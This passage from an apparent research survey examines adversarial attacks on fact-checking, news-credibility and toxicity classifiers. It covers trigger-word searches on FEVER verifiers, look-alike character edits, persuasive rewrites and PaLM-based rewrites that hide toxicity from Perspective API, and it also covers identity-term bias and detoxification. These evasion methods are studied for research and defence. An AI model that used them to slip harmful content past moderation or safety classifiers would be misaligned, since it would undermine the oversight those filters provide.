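*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) tests something similar from the other direction. It divides statements into "true" and "not true", moves one kind of "neither" statement (such as synthetic statements, fictional statements or noise) into the "true" group, and measures how far the judgments of the other statements shift. The same procedure could be applied to a safety classifier by relabeling only the vague statements, or only the fragments, and checking which change affects how it classifies statements about politics. This would show which parts of a mixed category the classifier depends on.

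A third option has also proved useful in training language models to answer questions. *TruthRL* (2025) compares a two-valued reward, which only separates correct answers from the rest, with a three-valued reward that also distinguishes declining to answer. The two-valued reward gave high accuracy but limited truthfulness, while the three-valued reward gave the best truthfulness with competitive accuracy. This loosely resembles the "neither" label, since in both cases a system without a middle option has to treat ignorance as one of the extremes. However, *TruthRL* trained the model that gives the answers, and did not search for text to fool the reward.

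Some later searches don't need a classifier of truth. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025), the testers specify a hallucination in advance and train a model to write prompts that produce it. A language model then judges whether the responses contain that hallucination, across 25 attempts for each one specified. Comparing a response with a description is much easier than deciding whether an arbitrary sentence is false, and it makes the search less likely to end in nonsense. But testers find only the falsehoods they thought of, whereas Casper and colleagues had set out to find failures that nobody had defined.

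Language models have also become more useful as a source of rewards. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, a judge model checks each response against a written list of criteria, with a separate list for each of many goals. The researchers, at NVIDIA, saw no significant reward hacking in this setup, unlike in their early experiments with one automatic detector and one goal. In the final test, the attacker's success rate rose from 34% to 85% on goals from training, as judged by a language model, and from 21% to 29% on new goals, as judged by separate detectors. The goals differed as well as the judges, so the smaller gain can't be attributed to the change of judges. The separate detectors still provide an outside measurement, which the 74% figure for political text lacked.

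Diversity rewards have also changed. The original reward compared only prompts within a batch, so each run could settle on variations of a single political sentence. Tava lists newer methods that reward the generator for novelty or for attacks unlike its earlier ones. Applied to the human-labeled classifier, such a method could push the generator away from Republicans and Obama once it had used them enough. The case for correct extrapolation would be much stronger if the next high-scoring texts were fluent falsehoods about medicine or history. If they were code or threats, the human labels would look no safer than ChatGPT's.

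## Fact-checking and news-credibility classifiers

The classifiers trained on CommonClaim and CREAK classified single sentences without any evidence to check them against. A claim verifier takes a claim and evidence, such as sentences from Wikipedia, and classifies whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or does neither. A news-credibility classifier takes only an article or post and estimates from its wording whether it is trustworthy. Evidence can in principle settle a claim, but wording is a reliable guide only to the extent that style is linked to truth. In practice, claim verifiers have often relied on wording too.

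### Giveaway phrases in FEVER

Developers have trained many claim verifiers on FEVER, a large collection of claims paired with Wikipedia sentences. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained BERT on FEVER's claims without the evidence. It still picked the correct label out of three 61.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for always giving the same answer. That was only about 8 percentage points behind NSMN, a leading verifier that used the evidence.

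Much of this accuracy came from negations, because the people who wrote FEVER's false claims often negated true ones. In the training data, "did not" came with the label "refuted" 83% of the time and "yet to" 90% of the time. General knowledge explains less of the accuracy, since a simpler classifier reached 57.3% with word representations learned from other text and 54.1% with random ones.

Schuster and colleagues then built a test set in which the claim alone gives no information about the verdict. They started with a pair such as a claim that Tim Roth is an English actor and evidence that supports it. They wrote a second pair in which both the claim and the evidence call him American, then matched each claim with the other pair's evidence. Each claim therefore appears once with evidence that supports it and once with evidence that refutes it. NSMN's accuracy fell from 81.8% on ordinary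 FEVER pairs to 58.7% on these new combinations, and BERT's fell from 86.2% to 58.3%.

NSMN's score of 58.7% looks close to guessing, but it shows that NSMN used the evidence at least some of the time. The original pairs were all ones NSMN had classified correctly, so a verifier that ignored the evidence would be wrong whenever an original claim was paired with the new evidence. It would be right on one of the two pairs containing the new claim, and so on only one in three of the new combinations. Re-weighting the training examples to weaken the giveaway phrases raised BERT to 61.6%, and the best later method listed in *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) reached 66%.

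### A search for trigger words

Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein (2020), in *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims*, looked for single words that would change a verifier's verdict when placed in front of many different claims. The verifier was a RoBERTa model trained on FEVER. Their gradient-guided search starts from a placeholder word a and picks the word w that minimizes

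(e_w − e_a) · ∇L

where e_w and e_a are the numerical representations of the two words, L is the verifier's loss for the verdict the search is aiming at, and ∇L is its average gradient over many claims. The product estimates how much the loss would change if w replaced a.

This search found very strong triggers, but many of them were negations. With "nothing" in front, the verifier's F1 on supported claims fell from 0.94 to 0.02. "Nothing" can also make a true claim false, in which case "refuted" is the right answer. Atanasova and colleagues therefore added a term from a second model, which rates how similar two sentences are in meaning:

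(e_w − e_a) · ∇L + (o_w − o_a) · ∇L′

Here o is a word's representation in the similarity model, and L′ is small when adding the word preserves the claim's meaning.

| Intended change of verdict | F1 with no added word | Strongest words, first search | Strongest words with the similarity term |
|---|---|---|---|
| supported to refuted | 0.94 | only (0.01), nothing (0.02), nobody (0.04) | never (0.05), every (0.64), didn (0.72) |
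| supported to not enough information | 0.94 | neither (0.05), none (0.07) | always (0.30), every (0.64), investors (0.70) |
| refuted to supported | 0.85 | some (0.69), sometimes (0.72) | over (0.76), about (0.77), her (0.77) |

For the ten words most effective at turning "supported" into "refuted", F1 averaged 0.06 in the first search and 0.70 in the second, which added the similarity term. Much of the apparent weakness was therefore probably the verifier responding correctly to claims whose meaning had changed. Even the second search returned "never", so the similarity model handles negation poorly, and "always" and "every" can make a claim stronger than its evidence supports. "Investors" is a more convincing spurious trigger because it is irrelevant to most of the claims. Verdicts on refuted claims were much harder to change, which suggests that the verifier had learned to treat negation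 as a sign of falsehood but had learned no equally strong sign of truth.

Adding a trigger word to the front of a claim usually makes it ungrammatical, so Atanasova and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write a new claim from a piece of evidence and five trigger words. They kept a claim only if it contained a trigger and a separate model gave it the intended label. The verifier's F1 was 0.64 on claims written with the second set of triggers, compared with 0.87 on FEVER. People rated the quality of these claims at 4.63 out of 5, though the claims the verifier misclassified include "Uganda is against the African Great Lakes region." Two annotators often disagreed about the correct label (their agreement was 0.38, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so some of the verifier's errors are debatable.

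### The BODEGA score

*Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2023) introduces BODEGA, a benchmark that rewards an attack for changing a classifier's verdict and penalizes it for changing the text. Its four tasks are verifying claims with FEVER and recognizing news articles from highly partisan outlets, sentences that use propaganda techniques, and Twitter threads that begin with a rumor. In the last three tasks, the "non-credible" label does not mean that a text is false. For example, journalists rated whole outlets, so an accurate report from a partisan outlet is labeled non-credible.

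The score for one altered text is

success × similarity of meaning × similarity of characters

Success is 1 if the verdict changes and 0 if it doesn't. BLEURT, a model made for evaluating machine-written text such as translations, scores similarity of meaning from 0 to 1. Character similarity is 1 − d/n, where d is the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other, and n is the length of the longer text.

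One of the benchmark's examples changes the year in a claim about the film *Hannah and Her Sisters* from 1986 to 1987. The claim and its evidence together have about 260 characters, so changing one digit gives a character similarity of 1 − 1/260, or 0.996. BODEGA averages the similarity of meaning over the claim and the evidence. If BLEURT gave the altered claim 0.8 and the unchanged evidence 1, the average would be 0.9 and the score would be 1 × 0.9 × 0.996, or about 0.90, which is close to the maximum. But the evidence still gives 1986, so the new claim is false. If the classifier had accepted the original claim, its new verdict was correct and the benchmark counted it as a failure.

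Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion examined the 20 highest-scoring changes in each task for one attack on their weakest classifier. Of these 80 changes, 14 substantially altered the meaning, including eight in the rumor task and five in claim verification. None of the 14 was in the propaganda task, where style matters most. In one propaganda example, the attack replaced "Despite" with "Given" before "the hysteria of the left". The classifier had labeled the original sentence as propaganda with 95% confidence, but it labeled the changed sentence as not propaganda, even though the loaded phrase was still there.

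Larger classifiers were not consistently more resistant to attack. In claim verification, the best attack on non-credible texts scored 0.41 against BERT and 0.52 against the 7-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma language model (higher scores mean more successful attacks). On partisan news, Gemma was more resistant, at 0.31 compared with 0.57 for BERT.

### Whether the meaning survived

In 2024 six teams attacked classifiers for BODEGA's tasks and a new task on COVID-19 misinformation at the CheckThat! evaluation lab. For *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6*, Przybyła, Wu and colleagues (2024) had people check 100 successful attacks from each team. All of these attacks targeted a RoBERTa claim-verification classifier that the organizers had trained on earlier attacks. Two people compared each altered text with the original, and a third settled disagreements.

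| Team | Verdict changed | Similarity of meaning | Similarity of characters | BODEGA score | Meaning kept, according to people | Verdict changed and meaning kept (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextTrojaners | 100% | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 7% | 7% |
| OpenFact | 100% | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 11% | 11% |
| TurQUaz | 100% | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.71 | 62% | 62% |
| Palöri | 100% | 0.68 | 0.97 | 0.66 | 14% | 14% |
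| MMU_NLP | 68% | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.51 | 96% | 65% |
| SINAI | 50% | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.44 | 99% | 50% |

The human ranking is almost the reverse of the automatic one. OpenFact's automatic score of 0.80 is the product of 1.00, 0.82 and 0.97, but its edits often changed dates and places, and only 11% of them kept the meaning. The last column is the share of changed verdicts multiplied by the share of successful attacks that kept the meaning. By that estimate, the classifier had a real weakness, because three teams changed its verdict on at least half of the texts without changing their meaning.

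Those three teams mainly altered characters, for example by replacing letters with look-alikes or splitting words with spaces. Such attacks reveal more about how the software processes text than about how it assesses truth, and developers could block some of them by converting look-alike characters to ordinary ones before classification.

### Machine-written style as a cue

In *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023) trained ten classifiers on true and fake news written by people and on fake news written by ChatGPT. Every machine-written article in the training data was fake, so the classifiers had a shortcut: any trace of ChatGPT's style predicted the label perfectly. On celebrity news, they caught 98% or more of ChatGPT's fakes but only 56 to 78% of the human-written ones.

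Su and colleagues then had ChatGPT paraphrase true articles, changing the style but keeping nearly the same content. The classifiers accepted 80 to 93% of the human-written true articles but only 24 to 58% of the paraphrased ones. Adding paraphrased true articles to the training data raised acceptance of the paraphrased ones to 89 to 95%. The classifiers had wrongly treated machine style as a sign of fake news, and the added training data largely corrected this.

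The shortcut of treating machine style as a sign of falsehood matters more now that newsrooms use language models. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) uses a set of 1,000 US news articles and opinion pieces from November 10 and 11, 2026, and a commercial detector labeled 188 of them as written by AI. The set may not be representative and the detector can be wrong, but a classifier that relies on this shortcut would probably flag many ordinary articles.

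### Detectors built on language models

A language model that judges news without special training can't learn shortcuts from a fake-news dataset, but it can still associate certain styles with lies. In *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026) asked three small open models whether articles were real or fake. They used existing rewrites that give fake articles the style of CNN or *The New York Times* and true articles the style of tabloids. On one collection, Llama 3 8B correctly classified 87% of the original articles and 37% of the most damaging set of rewrites.

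All three models scored below 50% on all three collections. A model that had merely lost its cues would score about 50%, so the lower scores are consistent with the models following the style. Their confidence also remained high, so a rule that sends only uncertain cases to a person would have missed many of the errors. In a separate comparison, neutral rewrites lowered accuracy only slightly, while sensational or emotional ones reduced it to 58–83% of its original value. An older model, GPT-3.5, wrote all the rewrites in that comparison, and Singh and colleagues caution that such unusual text might impair the models on any task. They suggest asking the models to identify the topic of the same articles as a control.

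Larger models have been given only a milder test. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) tested three of them on 50 true entertainment articles, before and after the articles were rewritten in the style of hard news. The share labeled fake stayed at 10% for DeepSeek-V3.2, rose from 2% to 4% for Claude Opus 4.6, and rose from 22% to 32% for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 changed two verdicts from fake to real and seven from real to fake. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 18% of the time. Sober rewrites also had little effect on the small models, so this result doesn't show that larger models would withstand sensational rewrites.

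Persuasive wording can mislead a fact-checking model even when the model has the correct evidence. In *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems*, Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rephrase claims with persuasion techniques, such as loaded or distracting language, and tested them on RoBERTa and two language models trained as verifiers. With the correct evidence supplied, a randomly chosen technique reduced accuracy by up to 17.9 percentage points. When the attacker could pick the most damaging of 15 versions of each claim, accuracy on the FEVER dataset fell to between 13% and 16%.

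That last figure probably overstates the weakness. Leite and colleagues had people label 690 rephrased claims and dropped eight techniques that preserved the label 80% of the time or less. For the other 15, fewer than 1.5% of the claims switched between true and false, but more may have become too vague to check. If 10% of versions became too vague, each independently, 79% of claims would have at least one such version among their 15. An attacker who always picks the most damaging version would tend to choose it.

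Verifiers that search the web for evidence are vulnerable too. *DECEIVE-AFC* (Ou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reduced the accuracy of such systems from 78.7% to 53.7% by rewriting only the claims.

### When wording cannot settle the truth

Most of these attacks change a classifier's verdict through edits meant to preserve the claim's meaning. A classifier that resists such edits can still be unable to judge truth, because a claim can become false while its wording stays the same, as with CommonClaim's statement that Obama is the current president. If a share p of the claims with a given wording are true, a classifier that sees only the wording can be right about at most the larger of p and 1 − p of them. In the crossed pairs built from FEVER, p is one half, so such a classifier can be right at most half the time.

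Paraphrases and hard negatives can make verdicts more stable, but raising this limit requires evidence or letting the classifier leave the question open. *LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the right answer depends on the available evidence, using 4,392 claims about news events from November 2025. The correct label was "ambiguous" for 84% of the claims with evidence from at least three days before each event, and for 34% with evidence up to three days afterwards.

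News-credibility classifiers usually have no such evidence, and their test scores can hide this. *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets* (2021) reports that an article's outlet and date make the task look easier than it is. A classifier can score well by recognizing an outlet's house style rather than assessing each article's credibility.

### New topics and events

Several studies test classifiers on events they can't have memorized, and the results are usually well above chance. In BODEGA's rumor task, classifiers were trained on threads about five events and tested on threads about a sixth, the attack on *Charlie Hebdo*. They scored an F1 between 0.62 and 0.76. If a third of the threads were rumors, as in the full dataset, flagging every thread would score 0.49. The threads include replies, though, so the classifiers may have picked up on other users' doubts.

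*Debate-to-Detect* (2025) tested GPT-4o on 596 Chinese news items published after its training data ended. It classified 74.5% of them correctly, or 83.9% with a method based on debate. Labeling every item real would have scored 57%. The items came from a site that debunks rumors, and rumors may differ in tone from true news. *Towards Real-Time Fake News Detection under Evidence Scarcity* (2025) found that detectors lost much of their accuracy on other news from 2025, though those that used outside information generally did better. In *Many Ways to Be Fake* (2026), GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash were more accurate on news about AI and technology than on news about COVID-19 and public health.

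*LiveFact* comes closest to separating reasoning from memory. The best of 22 language models scored 72.4% on its new events. Xu and colleagues also replace the names in the claim, the evidence and the background with invented ones, which should leave the verdict unchanged. They multiply the resulting loss of accuracy by the share of verdicts that changed, and treat a high product as a sign of memorized or spurious cues. But the product can miss such cues. If as many verdicts become wrong as become right, accuracy stays the same and the product is zero, however many verdicts changed.

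None of these studies shows that a classifier that reads only wording extrapolates correctly. The above-chance scores could reflect some general sense of what is plausible, or a difference in style between true and false items. For models that receive evidence, crossed pairs like Schuster and colleagues', written about events after the model's training data ended, would remove the style difference. A model without evidence would score 50% on them, however well it recognized suspicious prose.

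## Toxicity scores used to train and filter language models

A classifier that sees only the text is more likely to succeed at detecting toxicity than at detecting false claims, because wording is usually better evidence of rudeness than of truth. For most of the past decade, the standard toxicity classifier was Perspective API, a free online service that takes a short text and returns a score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched it in 2017, and publishers used it to moderate comment sections. Researchers also used it to clean language models' training data and grade their output. They called this work detoxification, and because it aims to lower the classifier's scores, it is also a search against the classifier.

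### Perspective and the CivilComments data

Jigsaw calls a comment toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to drive people out of a discussion. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study Jigsaw's Perspective API. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues point out that the instructions for raters joined the two conditions with "or", so a rude comment that would drive nobody away could still be labeled toxic. Jigsaw also retrained the model without publishing version numbers. When other researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic.

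Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says Perspective API will shut down after December 31, 2026. Hartmann and colleagues have released its scores for 5.9 million texts so that people can keep studying it. Jigsaw's labels will also remain in use, because Detoxify, the most popular open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's public datasets.

*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) introduced one of those datasets, CivilComments. It contains 1.8 million comments from online forums, which crowdworkers labeled under Perspective's instructions. For 450,000 of the comments, they also recorded which groups of people the comment mentions. Overall, 8% of the comments are toxic, compared with 28% of those that refer to homosexuality.

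### Lowering the score as a search

In this search for low scores, the set C of allowed texts is whatever the language model might write. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, tried three ways of lowering the scores of a model with 1.4 billion parameters:

- For training-data filtering, they scored every training document with Perspective, dropped those above a threshold and trained a new model on the rest. The strictest threshold, 0.05, left 22% of the documents.
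- For output filtering, the model writes up to four continuations of a prompt. The program returns the first one that a BERT classifier scores below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring one if none qualifies.
- In steered decoding, a small toxicity classifier reads the model's internal activations as it writes. The classifier's gradient shows how to shift the activations to make the next words score lower, and a penalty keeps the model's predictions close to the original ones.

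Output filtering searches over four texts, and steered decoding uses gradients to search by changing activations instead of tokens. Training-data filtering works more slowly, by changing which texts the model is likely to produce. All three can lower toxicity scores by avoiding toxic text or by avoiding harmless text that the classifier mistakes for toxic. The toxicity trial by Casper and colleagues pushed the classifier's score up, so the same mistakes would have appeared as harmless text with high scores. A search for low scores hides these mistakes because it leaves that text out.

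Welbl and colleagues measured the effect with RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings from the web. The model wrote 25 short continuations for each opening, and the researchers counted how often at least one continuation scored above 0.5 on Perspective.

| Method | No prompt | Harmless prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 44% | 87% |
| Training-data filtering at 0.05 | 4% | 17% | 41% |
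| Output filtering | 1% | 5% | 31% |
| Steered decoding | 5% | 25% | 76% |
| All three | 0% | 1% | 8% |

With training-data filtering, Perspective was used both to select the model's training data and to evaluate the model. Hartmann and colleagues warn that this conceals errors, because a model that inherits the classifier's biases gets good scores from it. To avoid this problem, Welbl and colleagues used BERT for output filtering, but the two classifiers were only partly independent. They had trained BERT on CivilComments, so both classifiers could have learned to associate the same harmless words with toxicity.

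### What people found in the flagged text

Welbl and colleagues then had people rate 300 continuations for each setting, with at least three raters per text. High scores had become rare, so the researchers oversampled high-scoring texts and corrected for this in the averages. Detoxification lowered average human toxicity ratings roughly as much as it lowered Perspective's scores, and the text stayed about as grammatical and comprehensible as before.

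For texts that Perspective scored above 0.75, its average score stayed at about 0.85 however strong the detoxification was, while the average human rating fell to near zero, according to a chart in the summary that Welbl and colleagues published. Most of the texts that the classifier still scored as highly toxic were therefore false positives. The evidence is weakest for the strongest treatment, which combined all three methods. The sampling plan called for 45 texts from the top band of scores in each setting, but the team had only three for this one.

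The paper prints seven false positives on harmless subjects such as beer, salmon and music lessons, with scores from 0.81 to 0.95. Five contain a word such as "spiciness" or "spiccato", whose first four letters spell an ethnic slur, and another advertises a music app called "Idiot". Perspective may have been reacting to parts of words. An easy test would be to replace "spiciness" with "heat" and score the text again.

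Other false positives named a group of people. Of the texts from the most strictly filtered model that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay", compared with 4.1% for the unfiltered model. This increase could occur without growing bias, because filtering may have removed mostly other flagged texts. If it removed nine tenths of those and none containing "gay", the share would rise from 4.1% to about 30%. One member of the team read 50 random continuations as a rough check on the flags and judged 34% to be toxic, 34% unclear and 32% false positives.

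### How rarity produces false positives

A classifier can produce mostly false positives without having any spurious trigger. Suppose it catches a share r of toxic texts and wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones. If a share p of all texts is toxic, its precision, meaning the share of flagged texts that are really toxic, is

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

Suppose a classifier flags 90% of toxic texts (r) and 1% of non-toxic texts (f). If 1% of 10,000 texts are toxic, it correctly flags 90 and wrongly flags 99, so its precision is about 48%. If only 0.01% are toxic, it correctly flags 0.9 texts on average and wrongly flags about 100, so its precision is about 0.9%, even though r and f haven't changed. Detoxification has this effect because it removes toxic texts, so a larger share of the texts the classifier still flags are false positives.

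The scores need the same correction. Welbl and colleagues treat a Perspective score of 0.7 as a 70% probability that people would call the text toxic. But Hartmann and colleagues report that Jigsaw normalized the scores on a set in which half the texts were toxic, an even split like that of the CREAK data. If so, the scores are too high wherever toxicity is rare. Where 1% of texts are toxic, a score of 0.75 corresponds to odds of 3 × 1/99, or a probability of about 3%. The near-zero human ratings are therefore roughly what successful detoxification should produce, even with an unbiased classifier.

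Rarity doesn't explain why some harmless texts get flagged more than others. In the unfiltered model's output, "gay" appeared in 0.7% of all continuations and 4.1% of the flagged ones, about six times as often. This doesn't prove that the word is a spurious trigger, because gay people receive more abuse than most others. In CivilComments, comments that refer to homosexuality are 3.5 times as likely to be toxic as the average comment, so even a perfect classifier would flag them more often. Showing that the word is a spurious trigger requires comparing harmless texts that differ only in the group they name.

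### Identity terms as spurious triggers

Early classifiers at Jigsaw, where Dixon, Li and colleagues worked, gave high toxicity scores to sentences like "I am a gay man". Their 2017 paper, *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, used 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages as training data. "Gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. If 9.6% of the training comments were toxic, as in the paper's test set, then about 58% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic, and a classifier that flagged all of them would have been right more often than not.

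For a counterfactual test, they wrote sentence templates, half toxic and half harmless, and filled each with different identity terms to make 77,000 sentences. A classifier should give "I am a gay person, ask me anything" the same label when "tall" or "Canadian" replaces "gay". The false-positive rates varied widely between terms.

They then added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used the affected terms harmlessly, matching their lengths to the comments where the imbalance was worst. This reduced the total difference in false-positive rates between terms by 29%, while adding the same number of random Wikipedia passages increased it by 5%. Accuracy on ordinary comments hardly changed. The comparison is good evidence that the imbalance caused at least part of the bias, since the two sets of passages differed mainly in whether they corrected the imbalance.

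Jigsaw used this method in later versions of Perspective, and Borkan and colleagues compared the first version with the sixth. Among template sentences containing "homosexual", the first version scored a toxic sentence higher than a harmless one 98% of the time. When the harmless sentence contained "homosexual" and the toxic one came from the rest of the set, it did so only 43% of the time. The classifier could separate abusive from harmless sentences about gay people, but the word itself raised the score so much that a single threshold couldn't work both for sentences containing it and for the rest. The toy classifier with its weight of +3.5 on "gay" has the same fault.

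The sixth version raised the figure from 43% to 91%. On real comments, scores improved mostly for short ones, where Jigsaw had added the most data. Scores did not improve for comments about Black and Asian people, groups for which Jigsaw had added no data. Balancing the data seems to correct scores for the particular words on the list.

### Text by and about minority groups

When a classifier treats a harmless word as toxic, optimizing a language model for low toxicity scores teaches it to avoid the word. Researchers measure the damage by the model's loss, the average of −ln p over the tokens of a text, where p is the probability the model gave to each token. A higher loss means the model predicts that kind of text less well.

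Before filtering, Welbl and colleagues' model had almost the same loss on Wikipedia sentences about female actors (3.414) and male actors (3.412). Filtering the training data raised the loss more on the sentences about women. Of the four ethnic groups they compared, text about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss before filtering and the largest increase after it. The loss also rose more on tweets in African-American English than on tweets in what the researchers call White-aligned English. Perspective's scoring may explain this difference, since it gave scores above 0.5 to 27.9% of the African-American English tweets and 15.4% of the White-aligned English tweets.

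In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) found a similar pattern with GPT-2 and four detoxification methods, all using CivilComments. They report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. Steered decoding multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on those that mention minority groups. They also varied the strength of GeDi, which uses a second, smaller language model to adjust the probability of each next word. Without GeDi, perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on White-aligned English. At GeDi's highest strength, it was almost 400 times as high. Each tweet had a version in both dialects, so a difference in topic can't explain the gap.

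Xu and colleagues blame the labels, because crowdworkers who don't know African-American English often mistake it for abuse, and because much real abuse mentions minorities. Both explanations fit the results of Dixon and colleagues, but Xu and colleagues did not test them by repeating the detoxification with corrected labels.

Loss can also make the damage look smaller than it is. Suppose an output filter accepts disfavored texts with a probability of only ε. The filtered model then gives such a text at least ε times its original probability, so over n tokens the loss per token rises by at most

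−(ln ε) / n

With ε = 10⁻⁸ and n = 100, the limit is 0.18. A filter could block practically every text about female actors and raise the measured loss by less than that. Welbl and colleagues therefore treat a large increase as a sign of bias but don't treat a small one as evidence that the filter is unbiased.

When the most strictly filtered model continued tweets, Perspective flagged at least one continuation as toxic for 22% of the prompts in African-American English and 14% of those in White-aligned English. Human raters read 100 continuations for each dialect and gave average toxicity ratings of 0.02 and 0.04 respectively, a difference well within the margin of error. The gap in Perspective's results therefore probably came at least partly from the classifier itself.

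### The 2023 benchmark against Perspective

In 2022 Jigsaw described a new generation of the model behind Perspective. For *Critical Perspectives*, Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023) wrote 250 sentences in ten categories to expose Perspective's weaknesses. Eight categories, including blackmail, stereotyping and sexual harassment, contain harm expressed without abusive words. The ninth contains harmless sentences meant to trigger false alarms, and the tenth contains neutral ones. Perspective scored an F1 of 0.08. It flagged 34 sentences, but only about nine of them were labeled toxic in the benchmark.

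This score is extremely low, but the design guaranteed a low one, because Piedras and colleagues accepted 15 of the 25 sentences in each harmful category only after checking that Perspective scored them below 0.5. They also supplied the human ratings themselves, and some of the intended harms are debatable, such as "It's weird how she's taller than her husband." GPT-3, given a few examples, reached an F1 of 0.61 on the benchmark. On 1,000 examples from an existing hate-speech benchmark, which nobody had selected to defeat Perspective, the difference shrank to 0.52 against 0.48.

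The benchmark's evidence about swear words is more useful. Perspective flagged all 18 harmless sentences that contained one, including expressions of joy or surprise. The same paper cites an earlier counterfactual test in which adding a swear word to "You are great" raised the score from 0.03 to 0.82. The second version is still a compliment, though raters might reasonably call it a little ruder. The benchmark's sentences show that the newer model still reacts to swear words in harmless sentences, but not how often this matters.

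### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Other commercial classifiers share Perspective's triggers. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati et al., 2025) tested moderation services from Jigsaw, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Microsoft with about five million queries. The services often relied on group names such as "black" to predict hate speech. They too often flagged reclaimed slurs, replies that argue against hate, and harmless texts about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people. They also missed hate expressed in coded or indirect language, especially against LGBTQIA+ people. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did somewhat better than the others, but all five made both kinds of error.

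Language models that classify text from written instructions no longer have to learn from a toxicity dataset. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four of them in September 2026: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. They used 421 templates from HateCheck, a published set of hate-speech tests, and filled each with the names of seven groups. For a group g, they calculated

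Δ = average over templates of (error for g − average error for the other six groups)

where an error counts as 1 and a correct verdict as 0. Because every group appears in the same templates, a group can't look worse merely because its test sentences were harder.

In the full HateCheck set, some groups seem to attract more false positives, but mainly because only their sentences include reclaimed slurs. Comparing harmless sentences that were identical except for the group named removed most of these differences. On these simple templates, then, the models seem largely free of the trigger that Dixon and colleagues found, though HateCheck dates from 2021 and may have been in their training data.

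The identity term still affected which hateful sentences the models missed. Hy4 missed statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, and DeepSeek missed them 4.4 points more often. All four models had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and harmless text) above 95%, so the usual summary figure did not show this difference. The models' explanations suggest that they applied a different standard to statements about women. In 22 of the 30 templates where Hy4 missed the version about women, it described the sentence as personal dislike or denied that it targeted a group, but cited protected status when the same sentence named another group. Such explanations may not reflect how a model reached its verdict.

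Wang and Song also tried adding HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, but the gap for women remained. One model also missed more hate against immigrants, whom the definition doesn't mention.

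## Kinds of harm absent from the examples

Perspective learned its bias against the word "gay" from examples in its training data. To study a kind of harm that the examples lack, researchers have to leave one out on purpose, and where they leave it out determines what they measure. In *Automated Adversarial Discovery for Safety Classifiers*, Lal, Lahoti and colleagues (2024) left a kind of harm out of the comments an automatic attacker started from, so they measured how far the attacker's search could reach. In *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, Martin and Roger (2026) left it out of a classifier's training data, so they measured how well the classifier itself extrapolated.

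### An attacker that starts without one kind of toxicity

Lal and colleagues wanted to automate the discovery of new kinds of attack, because existing methods mostly produced variations on known ones. They used CivilComments, whose raters had marked five kinds of toxicity: identity attacks (abuse aimed at a group), insults, obscenity, sexually explicit content and threats. For each kind, they picked 25 seed comments that did not contain it and had several programs rewrite them. The programs targeted Perspective without access to its weights.

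Two figures measure the result:

- Adversarial success is the share of rewritten comments that Perspective labels non-toxic.
- Dimensional diversity is the share that contain the hidden kind of toxicity.

A third figure, "both", is the share of comments that fool Perspective and also contain the hidden kind.

The simplest program replaced words with synonyms from WordNet, an electronic thesaurus. Polyjuice, a rewriting tool built on GPT-2, made eight kinds of edit, including negations, deletions and swapped phrases. Lal and colleagues' own method, discover-then-adapt, used Google's language model PaLM 2. The model first listed kinds of toxicity, either the top five reasons the seed comment was toxic or 25 kinds common on forums. It then rewrote the comment to include one of the listed kinds in a form that would be harder for a filter to detect. For example, it turned a sneer that someone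 must like Hitler into one that they must want women back in the kitchen.

Each cell below gives adversarial success, dimensional diversity and both, in that order.

| Hidden kind | Synonym replacement | Polyjuice | Discover-then-adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity attack | 6%, 10%, 0% | 44%, 7%, 2.8% | 22%, 26%, 5.0% |
| Sexually explicit | 20%, 16%, 0% | 46%, 8%, 0% | 32%, 14%, 3.5% |
| Insult | 16%, 24%, 0% | 35%, 5%, 0% | 26%, 19%, 3.6% |
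| Obscenity | 18%, 34%, 2.0% | 48%, 14%, 0.8% | 32%, 18%, 1.2% |
| Threat | 12%, 18%, 0% | 49%, 13%, 5.4% | 22%, 14%, 2.6% |

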